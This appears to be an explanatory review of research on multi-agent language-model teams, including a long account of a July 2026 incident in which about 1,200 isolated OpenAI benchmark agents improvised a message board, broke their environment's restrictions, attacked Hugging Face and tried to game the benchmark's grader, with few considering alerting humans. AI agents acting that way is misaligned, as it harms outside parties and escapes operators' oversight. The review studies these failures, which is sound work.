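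Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, suggest why. Voting cancels some errors on questions that take a single answer, but on tasks that take many actions, agents can end up with different understandings of the situation, and a mistake carries over into later steps. When they varied the team from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse. Debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents. Turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the number of turns.

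Their main experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It covered 260 configurations and used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. In an independent team, the agents never exchange messages, and a program joins their outputs. A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results. The members of a decentralized team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between members. The table gives the relative change from the single agent's average success rate for two of the four kinds of team.

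| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is hard to divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. A centralized team used its budget on coordination, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was immediate and every agent could see the inventory.

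Even in financial analysis, the independent teams achieved about 70% of the largest gain without exchanging messages. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from covering more material, and less from interaction.

Kim and colleagues matched the budget for reasoning, but apparently not the total number of tokens. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same average success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more convincing, but could also explain some of their gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models did worse together on software work than one did alone.

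### Is there a ceiling at 45%?

According to a statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, extra agents reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination still takes effort. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, although each combination was tested on only 20 problems. Average results on other tasks contradict the rule. In web browsing, where the single agent was well below 45%, independent teams performed about a third worse than the single agent, and on workplace tasks, where it was well above 45%, debating teams performed 5.6% better.

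The exact threshold has weak statistical support. It is a ratio of two coefficients, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is indistinguishable from zero. The claim that strong agents gain less from working in a team rests on the other coefficient, which is no longer a confirmed effect once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate remains significant on its own, but this means only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

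The model's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A version that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The full model picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those cases come from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

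Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break near 45% in the pooled data from the nine studies and found none. This counts against a general threshold, but it does not refute the rule for the tasks on which Kim and colleagues tested it, because only 18 of the 516 configurations came from their experiment. In one of the other studies, which gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did better on average at every budget from 500 tokens upwards, regardless of their initial accuracy.

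PACE also contains a simple model of how a ceiling could arise. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability c. The share p of agents that are right then changes by

(1 − p)a − pc

which is positive only when p is below a/(a + c). If a is 9% and c is 11%, the limit is 45%. One round lifts a group that starts at 30% to 33%, and lowers a group that starts at 60% to 57%. These rates are chosen to reproduce the 45%, and nobody has measured them in the teams that Kim and colleagues studied. But the model shows why a reliable test matters so much. If a test blocks changes from right to wrong, c falls towards zero and the limit rises towards 100%, so discussion can go on helping even strong agents.

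### Can a coordinator contain errors?

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, so agents have to check one another. From the logs of their runs, Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, debating teams 7.8 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 does not mean that a coordinator cuts failed tasks to a quarter.

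In the statistical model, error amplification does not significantly predict performance by itself (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate is significant (p = 0.02), which suggests that amplification does more damage on tasks that a single agent handles well. Kim and colleagues assigned one amplification value to each of the five arrangements, so the model can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

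There is still some evidence that a coordinator helps. Centralized teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks and left out information they already had far less often (8.3% against 24.1%). Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments (12.4%, against 1.8% for centralized teams).

### When do layers of agents amplify a weak signal?

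A coordinator can read only so many messages, so a very large team needs layers. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when layers help. In their model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and send their votes up a tree. Each parent receives b votes, takes the majority and passes the result to its own parent. An agent's lead over chance is μ = 2p − 1, where p is its probability of being right, so μ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an agent that is always right.

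Three quantities determine what happens to this lead:

- The fan-in b is the number of messages that one agent combines. It is at most W/m, where W is the amount of text the agent can read at once and m is the length of a message.
- The message fidelity γ is the fraction of the lead that survives transmission. Longer messages raise γ but leave room for fewer of them.
- The error correlation ρ is the probability that all b votes are copies of one another. Otherwise they are independent.

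A majority of b independent votes multiplies a small lead by a factor g, which is 1.5 for three votes and 1.875 for five. Copied votes leave it unchanged. Each layer therefore multiplies a small lead by

α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)g]

If α is above 1, the lead grows from layer to layer until it settles at a positive level. If α is 1 or less, the lead shrinks towards zero, so a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss.

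Take a fan-in of five and a fidelity of 0.6, one of the cases that Liu and colleagues simulated. Then α = 1.125 − 0.525ρ, which crosses 1 at a correlation of about 0.24. If each agent at the bottom is right 52.5% of the time, the top of the tree is right this often:

| Correlation ρ | α | Four layers (625 agents) | Unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 | 54.0% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 53.3% | 78% |
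| 0.4 | 0.915 | 51.8% | 50% |

The last column has a sharp transition, but no real team could come close to it. Ten layers would require almost ten million agents. With 625 agents, a correlation well above the threshold lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points compared with fully independent errors. Layers are also a poor substitute for having one agent read everything. If one agent could take in all 625 messages at the same fidelity, and the errors were independent, a simple majority would be right about 77% of the time.

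Amplification alone does not justify a team, because the same budget could go to one agent. Suppose that a single agent's lead grows as the power β of its computation. Before it levels off, the tree's lead grows as the power s of the number of agents, where

s = ln α / ln b

With a large enough budget, the tree overtakes the single agent if s is greater than β and the tree has not levelled off first. In the example with independent errors, s is only 0.07, so ten times as many agents increase the lead by about 18%. If ten times the computation helps a single agent more than that, the single agent outperforms the tree. Liu and colleagues also prove that s can never exceed one half in a tree of majority votes, even with perfect messages and independent errors.

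They tested the theory only on simulated votes that obey its assumptions. They argue that it explains the losses Kim and colleagues measured, but they did not estimate γ or ρ for those teams. Lowering ρ in practice may also achieve less than the formula predicts. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two small models, the correlation between their correct answers fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

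### Facts that no member holds alone

If every agent has the whole problem in front of it, messages can only help agents make better use of the information they already have. Agents have more reason to interact when the facts are spread across the group.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. They can tell whether the order is correct by exchanging these facts. But if they exchange only their estimates of the probability that the connectors match, each reports 50% whatever it has seen, and neither learns anything. This is an extreme case of synergy, because the answer can be found only from the two facts together. In a fuller version with several specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases,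 while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

The order of messages can matter too. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and told another agent which entry was needed. With 64 tokens for messages, Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent asked first. When the first agent instead had to send as many rows as would fit, without receiving a question, they answered 74 correctly. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference.

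A model can receive every fact it needs and still answer incorrectly. Given a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and it answered all 25 only when allowed more reasoning. A smaller Gemma model often failed at an earlier step, leaving the question out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

It was fairly clear which facts mattered in these tasks. Psychologists use a harder test called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version, five agents chose among four candidates. Four criteria known to all the agents favoured the wrong candidate. Six others favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those six. The agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

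| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |
| Debate with messages taken from other problems | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among the five agents without debate | 7.7% |

The debate beat the vote, and it also beat a vote among 30 answers that used nearly as many tokens as the debate. Agents did better still when they received irrelevant messages from other problems, so the debate's gain is not evidence that they pooled their facts. All five agents mentioned everything they alone knew in only 6% of problems. The real messages mostly kept the group on its first answer. When all five agents named the wrong candidate, an agent changed its answer 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time when the messages came from other problems.

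Other models have the same difficulty. PACE cites a benchmark of such problems (Li et al., 2026) on which groups running 15 different models were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with complete information.

Some agents withhold information that they are able to share. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help others at no loss to themselves. Groups running OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Automating one side of the communication separated lack of ability from lack of cooperation, and showed that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the ability, and small rewards for sharing improved the models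 that withheld information.

### How groups lose a correct answer

Even when one member has the right answer, the group may not adopt it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. On the same questions, teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three. Reasoning errors were less common in the larger teams, but these teams more often suppressed a correct minority.

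Part of that increase may occur because a larger group is more likely to contain a correct minority. If each agent has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one is right in 49% of groups of three and 79% of groups of seven. Pressure on the minority may also grow, since a lone dissenter faces two opponents in a group of three and six in a group of seven. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment on conformity, the influence of a unanimous group increased with its size until it had about five members.

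Debate can also create agreement on an answer that independent agents would have disputed. In PACE's test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, five debating agents ended unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Users who trust an answer because it is unanimous would therefore be misled far more often by the debate, although its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a vote with similar computation.

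Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates for comparison. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successes and the failures. A wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failures but only 8% of the successes, and agents agreed prematurely in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Some difference in these last two rates is inevitable, since a debate that recovers from its mistakes succeeds. Still, the equal rate of reasoning errors suggests that successful and failed debates differed less in how often agents made mistakes than in whether they corrected them.

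Access to evidence made a much larger difference than team size. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy reduced how often groups switched back and forth but not how often they failed.

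## What happened when isolated agents began to cooperate in July 2026?

Researchers or operators set up all the groups described so far, but in July 2026 a group formed that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found one another and began to cooperate. Agents in this group broke the restrictions on their test environment and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

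In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis by two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning, so they could often see what an agent had read before it acted.

### How the group grew

The agents shared a software installation service that did not keep their activity separate, so an agent could notice traces of the others. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible used the service to ask for help. Other agents came across the request and replied, and the agents began using the service as a message board.

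| Time since the first message | Agents that had taken part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| 5 days (end of July 13) | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

The board's early growth slowed rather than accelerated. It gained 53 agents in three hours but only 23 in the next three, and traffic fell from about 400 messages an hour to about 255. Perhaps the board had already reached most of the agents looking for help in that place. Later growth had an outside source, because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these joined. METR's graphs cover only agents that used the board at some point, so they don't show what share of the running agents joined each hour, and nobody can calculate a reproduction number from them.

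The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to reach some of the company's data. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and a third created a place on the board to organise the work. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

METR bases the 90% on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. Of all 1,200 participants, about 700, or 58%, joined the attack at some point. This share is presumably lower because some agents had stopped running before the attack started. Both percentages describe agents that had chosen to use the board, which would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents.

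### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

Ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator, although nobody had given it any authority. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other agents began to direct the attack.

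Most of the group's work was aimed at getting the benchmark's grader to accept answers to tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. The agents had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the group spent days on a problem that did not exist. The group was interested in Hugging Face mostly because it hoped to learn how the grader worked. Many agents could have formed this false belief separately by reading the same paper, but it also spread through the board. For example, the founder included it in the notes for its successor.

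Some experiments could only help other agents, because they revealed facts after an agent's run had ended. A message left on the board could still pass those facts on to the rest. Other experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator assigned long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. Another agent reasoned "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to end its run early, although it had a very large budget left.

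These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. They still let the group run experiments that no lone agent could have run. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. But the group did not find a general way to satisfy the imagined grader during the period METR studied, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

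### Rules for sharing

The agents developed rules for managing shared resources. An agent could post HOLD or STOP to halt an action, VETO to block a proposal, or name itself the owner of a file. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to the file. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Agents could also follow the rules in form only, as when one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

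Agents sometimes enforced ethical limits by vetoing each other's proposals. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first complied. Such restraint was rare, though agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one declined to join for that reason. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

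More than one agent seems to have independently invented the mailbox, a separate place where other agents could leave messages for its owner, and the convention then spread by copying. An agent created a mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the earlier attempt, and a few other agents on the same task began to use its mailbox. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within seven minutes, a further agent had inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes through the end of July 13.

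### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because two batches of agents with different starting times stopped together and METR had not seen agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out. The attack had also revealed little about the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. On July 13, Hugging Face shut them out of its systems.

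The decline is therefore weak evidence of how long such a group would last if nobody interfered. The board outlasted most of its members. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began to publish keys for signing their messages. A later set of agents then found the board and adopted the practice. On July 20, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents, and it has since tightened its isolation and monitoring.

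### Which mechanisms fit?

The board was a shared memory, and the agents coordinated largely through the traces they left there, as in stigmergy. A controlled experiment supports this part of the explanation. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents or that the store was shared. Both of these agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. When each agent had a private store instead, they succeeded in none of the runs.

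Agents rarely read each other's entries in the shared store unless the prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. With that instruction, agents running GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one run, because they looked at the store once, found it empty and never returned. The agents in July had more reason to keep looking, since many had tasks they could not finish and budgets that lasted for days. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

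Common goals also fit the evidence well. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Hard tasks also keep agents running longer, so agents working on them may have used the board because they wanted help or because they had more time to find it. METR's AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them, direct assignments or a division of labour in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

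Copying probably contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue harmful work that someone else appears to have started. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work in progress. Asking agents directly for the same action had less effect. The inserted records were artificial and the test covered only one step of transmission, so the results do not show that a whole cascade would follow.

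Positive feedback is harder to establish. Suppose 20% of the agents are taking part, and each of the others has a 50% chance per hour of reading about the breakthrough and joining, whatever the rest do. Participation then rises to 60%, 80% and 90% over three hours. If agents instead join at a rate proportional to the share already taking part, it can rise to 45%, 73% and 90%. Participation goes from 20% to 90% in both cases, but only the second involves feedback. The busiest hour for joining came more than three hours after the breakthrough, which fits the second curve better, but agents may simply have needed time to repeat the result and others to read about it.

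Most of the agents also ran the same model, so many may have behaved similarly without influencing one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances of a model.

### Had the agents learned to cooperate?

On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software service after a security problem, erasing an earlier message board. Agents had built new boards by July 8, so old messages cannot explain the restart. The main board's founder did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours before. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a similar case in which OpenAI agents, starting in May, left about 17,000 edits on a dormant German-language programming wiki under more than 3,700 names they had given themselves. Boards that appear repeatedly in different places point to a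 general tendency, not one unusual agent.

In its report, OpenAI attributes some of this tendency to training. The internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved had been trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI normally provides a tool for this collaboration, but in rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the habit generalised from training with the official tool. The agents were isolated in July and had no instruction to cooperate, but training had already rewarded their model for cooperating.

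Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tested the idea with publicly available models. They placed a single agent in a simulated environment where notes from other agents kept appearing. They tried to reproduce four behaviours, and asking those other agents for help was the hardest to elicit. The agent asked for help much more often when they told the model in its prompt that it had been trained to collaborate. A sentence in a prompt is a crude substitute for training. The researchers also say that the result depends strongly on which notes the agent sees, and they do not know which notes the real agents saw.

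Separating these causes would require controlled runs, which the July incident lacked, for example with solvable tasks, with private storage, or with a model that had never trained alongside others. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for reported agent failures, rebuilding each incident alongside a control that lacks only the suspected cause.

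### Limits of the investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 onwards. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of training relies on what OpenAI said. OpenAI could also redact the report, and it removed some figures, including details of the agents' budgets.

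During their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of activity on the board between July 7 and 13. But OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts by searching for signs of the board, so they show what participants did but not why most of the agents launched that week never took part.

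Individual actions had no recorded times, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent checked a clock. In a test on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Stretches of transcript with many clock readings were over-represented in the test. The hour-by-hour timeline is probably reliable, but the order of two actions close together in time, which matters for deciding who copied whom, is less certain.

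The team also had far too much text to read, so it left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR warns that the resulting summaries may make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The accounts of motives and teamwork depend more on such judgements than the counts of agents and messages do.

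## How can information that only the whole group carries be measured?

The investigators of the July incident had to read messages and reasoning to find out which agents depended on which. Information theory offers a way to look for dependence in a bare record of what each agent did in each round. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome Y is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

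A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If Y is a fair coin toss and X is an agent's report of it that is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. It therefore also detects relations that a correlation coefficient misses, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*.

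### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

If two agents together carry 1 bit about an outcome, that total does not show whether both knew the answer or neither did. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the total into parts, a method called partial information decomposition. Unique information (Un) is available from only one of the agents, redundant information (Red) from either of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from the two together:

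I(X₁; Y) = Un₁ + Red

I(X₂; Y) = Un₂ + Red

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Un₁ + Un₂ + Red + Syn

In the case of the two connectors, one agent knows which was ordered and the other knows which arrived. Whether the two differ is the exclusive-or of two independent bits. Each agent alone has 0 bits about the answer and the pair has 1 bit, so all of the information is synergistic. If both agents instead read the same coin toss, each has 1 bit about the result and the pair still has 1 bit, so all of the information is redundant.

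Most cases are mixed. Suppose two agents each approve half of all payments at random, and a payment goes through only if both approve it.

| Case | One agent alone | Both agents | Syn − Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Payment that needs both approvals | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.19 |

The last column follows from subtracting the first two equations from the third:

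Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

The rule that no part can be negative determines the remaining parts in the first two cases, but not in the payment case. There, the three equations have four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts.

Williams and Beer define redundancy by calculating how much each source reveals about each possible outcome, taking the smaller amount for each outcome, and averaging over the outcomes. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Both definitions give 0.31 bits of redundancy for the payment and therefore 0.50 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through a third definition for the same case. This one measures how much one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's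 decision, and it gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

### Predicting the next round

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, extended the method to systems that change over time. The sources are the present states of the parts, and the target is a later state. A group variable V, calculated from the parts, counts as emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that this predictive definition does not match the usual definitions of weak emergence, such as Bedau's.

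Rosas and colleagues give an example that is easy to restate with agents. Ten agents answer yes or no at random in every round, except that 90% of the time the number of yes answers stays even or stays odd from one round to the next. The answers of any nine or fewer agents give no information about the next round, but knowing whether the current count is even or odd gives 0.53 bits about whether the next one will be. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have an emergent variable of this kind if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about their joint future.

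Riedl and Rosas describe three tests based on this work. To measure *emergence capacity*, an investigator calculates the synergy for each pair of agents, meaning the information about the pair's next actions that their present actions give only when taken together. The group's score is the median over all pairs (45 for ten agents). The test requires no group variable, but it detects only synergy between two agents, so every pair in the even-or-odd example would score zero.

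The *unique information* test checks whether a chosen group variable has information about the future that no single agent has. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous of the three tests, but it requires the statistics of the whole system. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint states and over a million possible transitions from one round to the next, too many to observe each often enough for reliable statistics.

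The *practical criterion* needs much less data. It compares how well the group variable predicts itself with the sum of what the agents predict one by one:

Ψ = I(V(t); V(t + ℓ)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t + ℓ))

V(t) is the group variable now, V(t + ℓ) is its value ℓ rounds later, and Xₖ(t) is what agent k is doing now. In the even-or-odd example, Ψ = 0.53 − 0 = 0.53. A positive Ψ is sufficient evidence of synergy under any definition of redundancy, because the formula contains only ordinary mutual information.

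### How redundancy hides synergy

A negative Ψ is inconclusive. Suppose that three agents each give two yes-or-no answers per round. Their first answers are always identical and stay the same from round to round. Their second answers are random, except that the number of yeses stays even or stays odd. Let V consist of the shared first answer and whether the count of second answers is even. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth 2 bits, and one of those bits is synergistic. But each agent also knows the shared answer, so the sum over agents is 3 bits and

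Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1

The formula subtracts the shared bit three times, although the group has it only once. With ten such agents, Ψ would be −8, but the synergy would still be 1 bit.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back. Their simplest correction is n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. In the example, adding it gives −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, which equals the synergy. They applied it to a computer model of ten flocking birds, with the flock's centre as the group variable. For a tight flock whose birds all move alike, the average Ψ rose from −1.39 to 0.66. For real schools of ten fish, it rose from about zero to 0.98.

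The correction also changes how the flocks rank. Rosas and colleagues found the highest Ψ in looser flocks that keep forming and breaking up, which fits most people's idea of complex behaviour. When Sas and colleagues applied every order of the correction, the tight flock scored higher than the loose one.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied two of these tests, emergence capacity and the practical criterion, to language models. Ten agents running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

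Agents do badly in this game when they all behave identically. If the target is 83 and all ten agents guess 8, the total of 80 is too low. If they all then guess 9, the total of 90 is too high, and the group can alternate between the two indefinitely. To hit 83, the agents have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 8 and three guessing 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended searching by halving the range. The persona prompt added a fictional identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told the agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds. The share of groups that found the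 target did not differ significantly between the prompts.

For the practical criterion, the group variable was the group's error, meaning its total minus the target. After a correction for chance, Ψ was above zero on average with all three prompts. The effect was small, with a median of about 0.07 bits over all groups. Only 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from a slight shift across hundreds of groups.

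Some interdependence also comes with the game. After every round the program adds up the guesses and tells all ten agents on which side of the target the total fell. The total therefore influences everybody's next guess, while a single agent's guess has only a small effect on the total. To allow for this, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of a naive agent that does nothing but halve the range. Ψ stayed above zero in this check, but the results for emergence capacity depended heavily on how Riedl processed the data:

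| Emergence capacity | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses sorted into two bins: groups that passed individually | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three bins, straight-line trends removed: p-value | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Three bins, naive agent's behaviour removed: p-value | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the last row the stricter test and concludes that only the third prompt produced synergy beyond a common response to feedback. Riedl attributes the 0.99 in the row above to sparse data. That may be right, but removing trends differently reverses the order of the prompts, so which prompt produces more synergy remains unsettled.

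The result on stability is much clearer. Riedl measured how much information any three agents' guesses together gave about the group's next error, as a share of that error's entropy. This share was indistinguishable from zero with the plain and persona prompts and well above zero with the third prompt (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). However, three agents' guesses gave hardly more information than those of the best two of the three, so the stability came mainly from agents aligning with the same group signal.

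Riedl describes the third prompt as a control parameter that moves the group into a deep basin of attraction. The experiment does not establish this, because it compared three fixed prompts instead of changing anything gradually, and it did not test whether the groups returned to the same state after a disturbance.

### Synergy and redundancy together

The product of synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would succeed (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did by itself. According to Riedl, this means that each increased the other's benefit by 27%. This is plausible because the game requires both. With a target of 83, the agents have to agree that the right guess is around 8 or 9, which is redundant information, and then split between the two numbers, which requires complementary behaviour.

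The statistical support for this explanation is limited. Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Ten rounds contain nine transitions, and a pair of agents with two bins each has 16 possible transitions, so most of them never occur in the data. About 23% of the groups had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the others to compensate. Riedl also tested whether the third prompt raised success by raising synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

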